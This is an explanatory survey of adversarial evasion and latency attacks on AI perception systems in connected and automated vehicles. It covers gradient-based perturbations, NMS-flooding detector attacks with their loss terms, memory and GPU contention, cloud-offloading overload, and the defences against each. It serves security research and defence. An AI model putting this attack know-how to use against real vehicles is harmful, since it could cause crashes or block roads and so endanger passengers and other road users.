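# Denial-of-service and model-evasion attacks on AI systems in connected vehicles

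## The AI processing chain in a connected vehicle and how it is attacked

A connected vehicle is a road vehicle that exchanges data with other vehicles, roadside equipment, map and update servers, and sometimes staff in a control room. Many also have cameras and other sensors, and AI models that turn the sensor data into driving decisions. In a family car, the models may only keep the car in its lane or brake for a pedestrian. In a robotaxi, they do all the driving, with nobody behind the wheel.

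A connected vehicle's processing chain runs from sensor data and received messages to steering, braking and acceleration, with each model using the output of the one before it. An error or delay early in the chain can therefore affect braking, and attackers have two broad ways to cause one. An evasion attack manipulates an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output while in use. For example, a few stickers can lead a model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A denial-of-service attack makes a system too slow, unavailable or unable to act.

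### Following one camera frame

Suppose a vehicle's forward camera captures a frame of a cyclist riding ahead near the kerb. The image sensor records the scene as a grid of raw brightness values. An image processor turns this grid into a colour picture by correcting exposure and colour balance, reducing noise and resizing the image to the dimensions the next stage accepts. This processing matters for security mainly because any pattern an attacker puts into the scene has to survive it.

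The picture goes to an object detector, a neural network trained on many labelled road images. For each object, it outputs a box, a class such as "cyclist" and a confidence score. It tends to output several overlapping boxes for the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box until every box has been kept or deleted. NMS takes longer when there are more boxes, which makes it a common target for attacks that aim to slow the system down.

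The chain now has a list of objects for a single instant, which the object tracker links to earlier lists. The tracker estimates where each known object should be in the new frame, pairs the estimates with the new boxes and updates its records. A typical tracker opens a new record only after several matching detections, and keeps an old one for a while after the detections stop. If an attack hides the cyclist for only one frame, the tracker may well keep the cyclist's record until the next detection.

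Sensor fusion then combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, although in some designs it happens earlier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes early fusion, which merges raw data, mid fusion, which merges the intermediate features that networks compute, and late fusion, which merges finished decisions. With early or mid fusion, a manipulated camera image can corrupt the combined data before the system has checked the camera against the other sensors. Late fusion keeps each sensor's decisions separate, which makes them easier to compare, but it may lose some of the benefit of interpreting the sensors together.

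A prediction stage uses the fused list to estimate where the cyclist and everyone else will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a trajectory, a series of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed. The controller converts the trajectory into throttle, steering and brake commands, and the car slows a little and gives the cyclist more room. Meanwhile, the earlier stages are already processing new camera frames. Some newer driving systems merge several of these stages into one large network, so the boundaries between them are not always visible in the software.

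### The other inputs

LiDAR sensors time laser pulses to measure distance and produce a cloud of 3D points. They work well in the dark but less well in heavy rain, fog or snow. Radar measures range and speed in almost any weather, but at lower resolution. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last few metres for parking. Manufacturers use very different combinations of sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's recent vehicles, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system. If an attack fools only the cameras, other sensors therefore provide much more contradicting data in some vehicles than in others.

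Messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment can report a position, a speed or a hazard around a corner. In cooperative perception, they carry sensor data or computed features, which the receiving vehicle combines with its own. A message reporting an object the sender has already detected bypasses the receiving vehicle's cameras and detector, so a false report enters the chain late and undergoes fewer checks.

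The CAN bus, the shared message network that connects control units in most vehicles, supplies the AI processing chain with readings such as wheel speed. In many designs it also carries brake and steering commands. Cloud services provide maps, routes, and software and model updates. If an operator employs remote staff, they can advise a vehicle when its software cannot determine how to proceed.

### Who takes over when the chain fails

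The severity of a fault can depend on who is responsible for driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the taxonomy usually cited, sorts driving automation into levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports a human driver, who supervises it and performs the rest of the driving. If a camera fails and a lane-keeping feature switches itself off, the driver has to resume steering immediately. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which entered into force in September 2024, sets international rules for this kind of driver assistance.

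A Level 3 system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but a person must stay ready to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and continues to drive for at least several seconds. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the vehicle needs to respond, so the automated driving system must itself be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or stop where it is.

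This fallback can fail under a denial-of-service attack, because the attack may disable the automated driving system, which is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition. For that case, SAE International describes a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function, separate from the automated driving system, that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. In an evasion attack, the detector may miss a cyclist while every component works normally, so no fault appears and the fallback never starts.

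The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition in nearly the same way and calls the process of reaching it a "minimal risk manoeuvre". In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft global regulation on automated driving systems, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the vehicle is expected to end at a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly in its lane. The place where it stops may still be unsafe, and SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the draft's reporting rules, notes that the text does not define an unsafe stop location. For an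 attacker who only wants to block a road, triggering the stop may be enough.

CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance, where a person gives the vehicle guidance, from remote driving, where a person performs the driving task from elsewhere. The European Commission's 2022 text allows only assistance. A remote operator may ask the system to start a minimal risk manoeuvre or, once the vehicle has stopped, to move it at up to 6 km/h to a better spot nearby, but may not drive it. The operator can therefore help to clear a stranded vehicle but cannot be relied on to catch a detection error at 50 km/h.

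### Integrity, availability and the two attacks

An AI system has integrity if it produces the outputs it should, and availability if those outputs arrive reliably and on time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker. It defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference with other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to the system. Its privacy category covers the theft of information about a model or its training data.

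Evasion is an attack on the integrity of a trained model while it is in use. The attacker alters an input so that it still resembles the original by some measure of similarity but changes the model's output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Poisoning tampers with the training data or the model itself and can damage either integrity or availability.

Vassilev and colleagues classify the energy-latency attack, or latency attack, as an attack on availability. It is a denial-of-service attack whose input makes a model or a later stage do far more computation than normal, which increases computing time and energy use. Their taxonomy fits vehicles a little awkwardly. It associates the attack with query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs to a model and read the results, as with a cloud service. Someone who leaves an object beside a road controls part of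 the input but usually cannot read the results. The taxonomy also leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional cybersecurity, so it excludes flooding the CAN bus, although both flooding and a latency attack can keep a car from braking in time.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a latency attack differs from flooding a network with traffic. In a flood, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that they use up bandwidth or connections, and defenders respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. A latency attack can consist of one input of ordinary size. A camera still delivers the same number of frames per second, with the same number of pixels in each, so a filter that counts messages or bytes would not detect the attack. The extra work arises inside the processing chain, when a stage receives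 many more items than a normal scene would produce. With common forms of NMS, for instance, twice as many candidate boxes can mean about four times the work. Gu and colleagues compare this to older attacks on ordinary software, in which a short, carefully chosen text forces a program onto its slowest path.

A latency attack may also leave the model's output unchanged. A monitor that checks only whether the detector still finds the right cars could then report no fault, even though the results arrive too late to use. The acceptable delay depends on the rest of the vehicle, and a large slowdown of one stage can be harmless if there was time to spare.

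The line between evasion and denial-of-service attacks is not sharp. For *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues altered an image that contained two traffic signs. Their sign recognition model then detected more than 100 signs with high confidence. These false detections make this an evasion attack, but a later stage might also have to process all of them, which would add to its workload.

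### How an attacker finds the right change

A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input. Random noise rarely has much effect, so attackers usually find a better perturbation by adapting part of the training procedure. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

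The guide in both cases is the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value, which gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. One step of the standard method looks like this:

x_new = clip( x + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) ) )

Here x is the current image, y the correct answer, L the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient, plus or minus, for each pixel value. The clip operation limits how far each value can move from the original image, commonly to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Under that limit, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a difference most people would not notice. Vassilev and colleagues describe two well-known versions. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes a single step, while Projected Gradient Descent takes many small ones and applies the limit after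 each.

Such faint changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million values, and the method moves nearly all of them in the harmful direction at once. If the loss responded linearly and equally strongly to every value, these aligned changes would have roughly 1,100 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size (the square root of 1.2 million), because random changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are not that simple, but the estimate helps explain why an attack has so much more effect than random noise.

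To build a latency attack, the attacker replaces the loss with a proxy for computation, such as the number of boxes the detector passes on. To make a universal perturbation, the attacker repeats the procedure over many images until one fixed change works on most of them. This is useful on the road because an attacker without access to the live images cannot compute a new perturbation for every frame.

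The limit of 8 levels suits laboratory comparisons better than roads. To change every pixel by a precise small amount, an attacker must alter the image after the camera has taken it. This normally requires running code inside the vehicle, and an attacker who can do that may have simpler options. A printed patch at the roadside can be as bright and odd as its maker likes, but it covers only part of the view and has to work at different distances and angles and in different light. Researchers deal with this variation by optimising the pattern over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. People can usually see the resulting patch, though they may not find it suspicious.

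### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

Gupta and Passerone divide access into physical, remote and privileged, and warn against assuming that one attacker has all three. Gu and colleagues distinguish how an attack arrives from the stage it overloads. Together, the two surveys suggest five attacker positions for a vehicle.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker controls | Where it enters the chain |
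|---|---|---|
| Roadside object | A patch, sign or shaped object in view | Capture, by camera or LiDAR |
| Light or signal | Light, laser pulses or radio waves that reach a sensor | Capture |
| Compromised neighbouring vehicle | The content of messages and shared sensor data | Fusion or later |
| Code inside the vehicle | Images in memory, CAN bus traffic or computing time | Almost any stage |
| Tampered model | Training data or the model's internal numbers | Any stage that uses the model |

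The effort an attack requires varies widely. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch may be enough, LiDAR as medium, and radar as medium to high. Running code inside the vehicle gives the attacker the most control but requires breaking in first. Tampering with a model requires access to its training or storage. The damage then lasts until someone replaces the model, and there is no object at the roadside to find.

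Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know them and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. They report that recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for a cloud service but a large one for a moving car whose detector doesn't expose its confidence scores, although a patient attacker could buy the same model of car and experiment in private.

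The alternative is to design the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, found that universal perturbations for image classifiers transferred between different network designs. However, Gu and colleagues describe a recent practicality study in which four latency attacks on NMS failed to transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, a popular family of detectors. Transfer has to be measured for each attack, because success with one kind is little evidence that another will transfer.

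The attacker may also know about the defences and use that knowledge to design what is called an adaptive attack. This is a much harder test of a new defence than replaying an old attack. According to NIST, Tramèr and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that got around 13 published defences.

### Ranking the evidence

A digital test is the easiest to run but gives the weakest evidence about vehicles. Researchers alter image files or recorded sensor data, feed them to a model, and count its errors or measure its processing time. This can show that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone could exploit it from outside the car. Even an attack described as physical may have been tested only digitally. Gu and colleagues point out that this is true of Groundswell, a latency attack that its designers propose to deliver through a lens sticker or a projection.

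The next kind of test is closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated vehicle acts on the AI system's outputs and the scene responds, so a missed cyclist may lead to a collision. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) streamed adversarial images into the driving simulator CARLA to try to make three different driving systems stop or steer wrongly, and scored the attacks by measures such as route completion and lane infractions. Closed-loop results can differ sharply from those of a digital test. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still fail to affect the vehicle's behaviour once the test included tracking, planning and control.

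A test vehicle adds real lenses, weather, vibration and computing hardware, but its software is often a research system and its speeds are often low. Tests on commercial vehicles rank highest because they use the sensors and software that customers drive with. However, researchers can rarely see inside these systems, and each result applies to one vehicle model with one software version, which the manufacturer may since have changed.

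The order is rough. A printed patch filmed from a moving car, with no driving system attached, provides real optics but no feedback, while a simulation provides feedback but uses artificial images. It is hard to say in general which is more useful.

These tests do not show what criminals will choose to do. In 2021 Dede and colleagues wrote that the evidence on AI in automated vehicles came only from theory, laboratories and controlled settings. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion attacks outside research, but only in other fields, including face recognition and the detection of phishing websites. In the phishing case, analysts found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients.

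## How a slow stage makes the vehicle late

A perception result describes the road as it was when the sensor captured it. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 ms and 13.9 metres in a second. At 120 km/h, the distances are 3.3 and 33.3 metres. Suppose a cyclist swerves into the lane 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the detector finds the cyclist correctly but the planner gets the result a second late, the car has already covered the 12 metres, just as it would have if the detector had missed the cyclist.

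An accurate result can also mislead the planner if it arrives late, because the scene may have changed. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulation in which an attacker delayed valid LiDAR data on its way to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulated car made an emergency stop for a vehicle that had already passed.

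Much smaller delays can also have effects. *ADPerf* (2025) slowed the LiDAR obstacle detectors of two driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, by up to 11.5 ms on average. The share of dropped frames rose by 9%, and the predictions of where other road users would go changed significantly, even though a car at 50 km/h moves only 16 cm in 11.5 ms.

### How much slowdown it takes

A result's deadline is the time by which the vehicle needs it, and slack is the time left before the deadline when the result arrives. Deadlines vary between driving systems. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a version of Autoware with a 20 ms deadline for working out the car's position, a perception stage that runs every 100 ms and a controller that runs every 30 ms. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2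 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) reports that developers typically consider a delay of 100 ms acceptable for the whole chain, from sensor to control output.

Suppose the stages run one after another and normally take a total time T. One stage accounts for a share f of that time, and an attack makes it A times slower. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, while the attacked stage now takes AfT. The new total is

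(1 − f)T + AfT = T · [1 + f(A − 1)]

The chain misses its deadline D only if this total is greater than D. Solving for A gives

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

For example, a chain that normally takes 40 ms and has a deadline of 100 ms has 60 ms of slack. If the attacked stage accounts for a tenth of the normal time (f = 0.1), it takes 4 ms, and the attack has to make it take more than 16 times as long for the chain to miss its deadline. If the stage accounts for half (f = 0.5), it takes 20 ms, and making it take more than 4 times as long is enough.

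A reported slowdown is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless f, T and D are also known. Gu and colleagues, who give this formula in their survey of latency attacks, cite SlowTrack, which slowed the object tracker by a factor of 453.8 on average but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of only 28.4. The formula implies that the tracker normally took about 6% of the pipeline's time.

Slack also varies from moment to moment. Yano and Azumi note that execution time depends strongly on the number of objects and the density of the LiDAR points. If a crowded junction raises T from 40 to 80 ms, the two thresholds in the example fall from 16 to 3.5 and from 4 to 1.5. The same attack could be harmless on an empty road but cause missed deadlines in town, where more people are at risk.

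### Where the formula needs correcting

Many chains have parallel branches. In Autoware, localisation, which works out the car's position, runs alongside perception, and the planner needs the output of both. If localisation takes 15 ms and perception takes 30 ms, an attacker can double the localisation time without making the planner wait longer. Only delays on the slowest branch, called the critical path, add directly to the total.

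The quantity the attacker is trying to increase may also have a ceiling. For example, a detector can output only a limited number of candidate boxes. If the slowdown at that ceiling is below the threshold, the attack cannot cause a missed deadline, however well the attacker designs it.

Timeouts and size limits change the kind of damage an attack does. A stage that stops after 50 ms will not delay the car for a second, but it may pass on an incomplete result or nothing. Gu and colleagues describe tests of AESOP, an attack on a pipeline of several models, in which the defenders tried batching, limited buffers and confidence thresholds. With these defenses, the pipeline either lost most of its throughput or discarded 96.7% of its data.

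Delays can accumulate from frame to frame. Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 100 ms and one stage needs 120 ms to process each. If the software processes every frame in order, each result is delayed 20 ms more than the one before, and the fiftieth arrives 1.1 seconds after its image. Developers can prevent this by discarding old frames, but the software then processes fewer images of the road.

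The effect of a missed deadline depends on what the vehicle does with late data. In *An Empirical Study of Performance Interference*, Li, Wang and colleagues examined 241 timing bugs in open-source robotics and driving projects, including 55 in Apollo and 17 in Autoware. The software most often handled a late task by aborting it and triggering a safety response, such as setting the speed to zero, or by estimating the missing data with a predictive model. Most of the software could filter out an occasional fault, and harm usually required several abnormal timings in a row.

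### Slowing the chain from another program

An attacker can also slow a stage without changing its input, because programs on the same chip share resources even when each has its own processor core. One is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. If a hostile program keeps filling the cache with its own data, the driving software has to fetch what it needs from the much slower main memory. Programs also share main memory's limited bandwidth, so one that writes constantly makes the others wait.

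Neural networks usually run on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which other programs can also keep busy. On many embedded chips, the GPU shares main memory with the CPU cores. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) found that memory-heavy programs on those cores could severely slow GPU work.

To exploit this, the attacker needs to run code on the same chip, perhaps through a compromised media app, but that code doesn't need permission to read or change the driving software's data. Car makers have reasons to put more functions on one computer. According to Yano and Azumi, full physical separation uses up an embedded system's limited computing power, electricity and weight allowance.

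*DeepPicar* (2017) measured the effect on a low-cost autonomous car controlled by a neural network. The researchers ran the network on one core and a growing number of test programs on the others. Each test program read or wrote a large array. The writing programs made the network take up to 11.6 times as long, while the reading programs slowed it much less. In a similar test in *RT-Gang* (2019), the DeepPicar network used two cores of a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobby computer, and a memory-writing program used the other two. The network ran 10.33 times slower, while the writing program, which plays the attacker's role, ran only 1.05 times slower.

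Contention can slow several stages at once, which makes f larger. If it slows the whole chain equally, f is 1 and the threshold in the earlier example is only 2.5. But these tests used hardware far weaker than a robotaxi's and a program chosen to cause the worst interference.

Two more recent attacks, neither tested on a vehicle, achieve larger slowdowns on other hardware. Memory chips consist of banks that can work in parallel. In *SBA*, Mamandipoor, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) concentrated writes on a single bank and slowed memory-intensive programs on other cores more than a thousandfold, while using less than 1 GB/s of bandwidth. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) reports that an unprivileged program can slow another program's GPU work by tens to hundreds of times when they share part of the GPU, though the effect was far smaller on the V100,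 an older model.

Shorter delays may serve an attacker better than the longest possible ones. Li and colleagues found that crude flooding often triggered a fail-safe, so they built TimeTrap, which delays selected tasks by amounts too small to trigger one. Its attacking program had no special privileges and a lower priority than every other task. On a small indoor robot, TimeTrap delayed the task that builds the map for motion planning, and the robot planned its path from data that was off by 0.76 seconds. A robotic arm under a similar attack hit a table. The researchers also ran TimeTrap on simulated self-driving cars, and note that attacking complex systems such as Apollo and Autoware may require delaying as many as three tasks at once.

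The clearest evidence from a real vehicle involves an accidental software design flaw that Liu, Wagle and colleagues (2024) investigated in *Autonomy Today*. In 2022, a test vehicle from the self-driving company WeRide kept switching to its backup system. The total delay had risen by 30% at those moments, evidently more than the car could tolerate. Starting a neural network on the GPU normally took about 30 microseconds but sometimes took 2 ms. The GPU was idle while the start command waited on the CPU for a software lock that data-copying commands kept taking first. In laboratory tests, similar waits exceeded 100 ms or never ended.

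The engineers needed three hours of continuous running to reproduce the fault, so a short test would probably have missed it. No attacker was involved, and nobody has shown that one could trigger the fault on demand in that car. But the fault shows that a modest delay in an obscure component can take a self-driving system out of service.

### Overloading a shared cloud service

The shared resource can also be outside the vehicle. Some AI systems run a small model on the device and send, or offload, inputs to a larger one in the cloud when the small model's confidence is low. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked the offloading decision in *GateDrain*. Their small model assigned a probability to each possible answer, and the system offloaded an image if the gap between the top two probabilities was below 0.72. The attack adjusted the image to narrow that gap.

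On 1,000 test images, the white-box version raised offloading from 46.3% to 99.9% with changes of at most half a brightness level out of 255. Random noise had reached only 90.9%, even at 16 levels. A universal perturbation raised offloading to 78.75% on a separate set of images. An attacker who can choose the images would not need perturbations, since some ordinary images already make the model uncertain.

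The attack roughly doubles the cloud work per request, but it can increase the waiting time by much more. In the simplest queue model, the average wait is ρ/(μ(1 − ρ)), where μ is the number of requests the server can complete per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. The cloud server could complete about 36.5 requests per second. By this formula, raising the load by about half, from 63% to 93% of capacity, increases the average wait almost eightfold, from 47 ms to 364 ms.

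For the full test, the researchers simulated a queue with limited space, using processing times measured on a real GPU. When half of the 50 clients sent altered images, the server's load rose from 63% of its capacity to about 100%, although the total number of requests stayed the same. The other users' 99th-percentile delay, which only 1% of their cloud requests exceed, rose from 166 to 1,737 ms when requests arrived at random. Across four arrival patterns, the attack multiplied this delay by 2.26 to 12.8. The increase was smallest when all clients sent their requests in sync, because the queue was already slow before the attack.

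The test did not involve vehicles. The researchers used small, everyday images, altered them only as digital files, and left out network delay. A vehicle would risk a late driving decision only if it offloaded uncertain inputs and waited for the answers.

### Keeping the vehicle's own stages on time

Engineers traditionally try to guarantee deadlines by finding each task's worst-case execution time. Yano and Azumi explain that this works poorly for driving software because running times vary so much with the scene, the hardware and other programs that a single fixed limit becomes far too pessimistic. The longest time seen in testing, plus a safety margin, can still be too short. Gu and colleagues warn that a worst case based on ordinary inputs is unsafe when an attacker can choose inputs that increase the work. Researchers have proposed estimating the probability of a long delay instead,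 but estimates based on normal driving do not cover delays an attacker causes.

Resource partitioning limits what each program can use. MemGuard, a Linux module used in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), counts how often each core accesses memory and makes a core that reaches its limit wait for the next period. The drone researchers needed this because software containers, which isolate programs from one another, limited how much memory a program occupied but not how often the program accessed memory. The single-bank attack evades existing limits on memory bandwidth because it uses so little, and Mamandipoor and colleagues instead propose slowing programs that show signs of causing sustained contention.

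GPU partitioning is less mature on small boards. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) compared several methods on Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards, and only one could limit each process's share of the GPU. That method would not have helped the WeRide car, whose GPU was idle. RT-Gang is stricter and runs one time-critical task at a time across all the cores. This stops those tasks from interfering with each other but may leave some cores idle.

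Priorities help when tasks compete for a core, but they do not control access to the cache or main memory. TimeTrap succeeded with the lowest priority on the system. Locks can also defeat priorities, because an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one to release a lock. Liu and colleagues found that even QNX, an operating system certified for safety-critical use, was subject to such delays.

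A watchdog timer raises an alarm if a task does not report in time. It can catch a frozen or very slow stage without identifying the cause, but the alarm may come too late for a safe response. Yano and Azumi therefore favour checking a task's progress while it is still running. Making the alarm less sensitive reduces unnecessary interventions but can let through the small delays TimeTrap uses. The backup also needs resources that the attack cannot exhaust. The Autoware design runs the software needed for an emergency stop on both the main computer and a second control unit.

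### Limiting the cloud queue

GateDrain first tested twelve input filters to remove the perturbation before it reached the small model, including JPEG compression, added noise and median blurring. Against the original attack, the best filter reduced offloading only to 85.6%. Adaptive attacks brought it back to at least 99.8% in every case. The strongest filters also made the small model less accurate on normal images and sent more of those images to the cloud.

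Limits on the queue worked better because they do not depend on recognising an attack. The researchers gave each client a budget for cloud requests, reserved part of the queue for authenticated clients and served those clients first. An optional admission cap limited how many items all unauthenticated clients together could send into a stage. To test the limits, the researchers split each attacker into ten identities so that each identity stayed within its budget.

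| Queue policy | 99th-percentile delay, authenticated users | 99th-percentile delay, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated cloud requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Budgets only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Budgets, reserved space and priority | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| The same, plus the shared cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

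Per-source budgets alone did almost nothing against the split identities. Giving authenticated users priority protected them but made everyone else wait far longer. The shared cap kept delays short for both groups, but the service refused about half of the legitimate unauthenticated requests. Those users got the small model's answer instead, and estimated accuracy across all legitimate users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

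A robotaxi operator could avoid most of these refusals by authenticating its whole fleet. But an altered roadside sign could make legitimate vehicles send the extra requests, with valid credentials and high priority. The per-vehicle budget would then be the main protection, and the GateDrain experiments did not test it against a fleet whose vehicles had all encountered the same sign.

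## Flooding the object detector with false candidates

The slowdowns described so far came from hostile programs on the vehicle's computer or an overloaded cloud server. An attacker can also slow the object detector through the image alone, by making it propose thousands of objects that do not exist. Most of the extra computation then happens in NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes.

### Why the work grows so fast

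A YOLO-family detector proposes the same number of boxes for every image of a given size, whatever the scene contains. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, YOLOv5 uses three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and proposes three boxes per cell, for a total of 25,200 candidate boxes. In a normal scene, nearly all of them cover empty road, sky or buildings and have very low confidence scores.

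Greedy NMS, the most common version, turns these candidates into a short list of objects:

1. It discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold, by default 0.25 in YOLOv5.
2. It sorts the remaining boxes by confidence.
3. It keeps the box at the top of the list.
4. It measures how much each of the other boxes overlaps the one it has just kept, and discards those that overlap too much. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
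5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with the best box still on the list, until none is left.

Suppose three boxes around a cyclist and one around a parked car pass the first step. NMS keeps the cyclist's best box, compares it with the other three and discards the two duplicates. Only the car's box is left, so three comparisons were enough. If none of the four boxes had overlapped, NMS would have needed 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For n boxes that do not overlap, the total is

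(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2

A set of 101 candidates has 5,050 possible pairs, and a set of 19,000 has about 180 million. This growth is quadratic, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found by both analysis and measurement in *Overload*. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) call the worst case factorial in *Phantom Sponges*, but that would require multiplying the numbers of comparisons for each successive candidate instead of adding them.

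Chen and colleagues timed NMS with synthetic boxes on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. In one test all the boxes were identical, so NMS could discard every duplicate in the first round, while in another it could discard none. For the same number of candidates, the second case took only about twice as long. Raising the number of candidates increased the time by a factor of up to 20. With few candidates, however, the time hardly changed, because fixed overheads dominated. The attacker therefore mainly needs to get as many boxes as possible past the confidence threshold, and whether NMS discards them afterwards matters much less.

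### From sponge examples to false boxes

Attacks on a model's running time go back to 2021, when Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. Some chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves fewer zeros to skip. It can also make a language model process and generate more text. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often raised the energy use and delay of language models about 30-fold, and one raised the response time of a cloud translation service from 1 ms to 6 seconds. The effect on images was much weaker. A later study measured at most about 3% more energy use in image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

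Shapira and colleagues tried the same approach on YOLO, but it failed because most of the network's internal values were already nonzero, so they targeted NMS instead. An earlier attack, Daedalus, had filled a detector's output with small false boxes, mainly to ruin accuracy. *Phantom Sponges* used a universal perturbation to cause delay, and tried to preserve the real detections so that the attack would take longer to notice.

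The optimisation adjusts the perturbation to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = λ₁ · L_conf + λ₂ · L_area + λ₃ · L_keep

L_conf measures how far the rejected candidates are below the confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a box with a score of 0.10 contributes 0.15, while a box that has already passed contributes nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on boxes that would not yet reach NMS. L_area is the average area of the boxes that pass. Smaller boxes overlap less, so more of them survive each round of suppression. L_keep is small if each object detected in the original image still has a closely matching box in the altered one. The three λ values set the relative weights of the three terms.

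The first and third aims conflict. When Shapira and colleagues gave no weight to keeping the real detections, 19,200 candidates reached NMS but only 18% of the original objects remained. A more balanced version produced 13,800 candidates and kept 56%. In their main result, the attack increased processing time by 45% and kept 77% of the objects. In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames per second. Random noise of the same strength caused no such slowdown and made NMS slightly faster.

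*Overload* drops the terms for area and overlap because the timing tests had shown that the number of candidates matters most. It adds spatial attention, which divides the image into a grid and shifts the attack towards cells where it can still create more boxes. On the Jetson NX, the attack increased the small YOLOv5 model's processing time from about 16.4 ms per image to roughly 210 ms, about 13 times as long. Over 90% of the images produced more than 20,000 false objects each, close to the maximum of 25,200. But *Overload* needs a separate perturbation for every image.

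### Groundswell and the shrinking slowdown

Keeping the real detections takes the attacker a lot of computation, because the third term in *Phantom Sponges* compares boxes pair by pair, and a successful attack produces thousands of boxes. Xia, Gao and Shi's *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (2026) presented Groundswell, a method that needs less computation. In pictures from a car's forward camera, most road users appear in a horizontal band across the middle, with sky above and road surface below. In 2,000 driving images, a band covering 30% of the picture contained over 71% of the objects. Groundswell therefore places its perturbation only above and below such a band, and widens or narrows the band until it contains the share of objects the attacker wants to preserve. This halved the processor load during optimisation and cut the time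 by about 80%.

The results show that a large increase in the number of candidates can produce a much smaller increase in total running time. All these times come from one fast desktop graphics card.

| Detector and attack | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Original detections kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv5s, no attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s, strongest version | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
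| YOLOv5s, stealthiest version | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |
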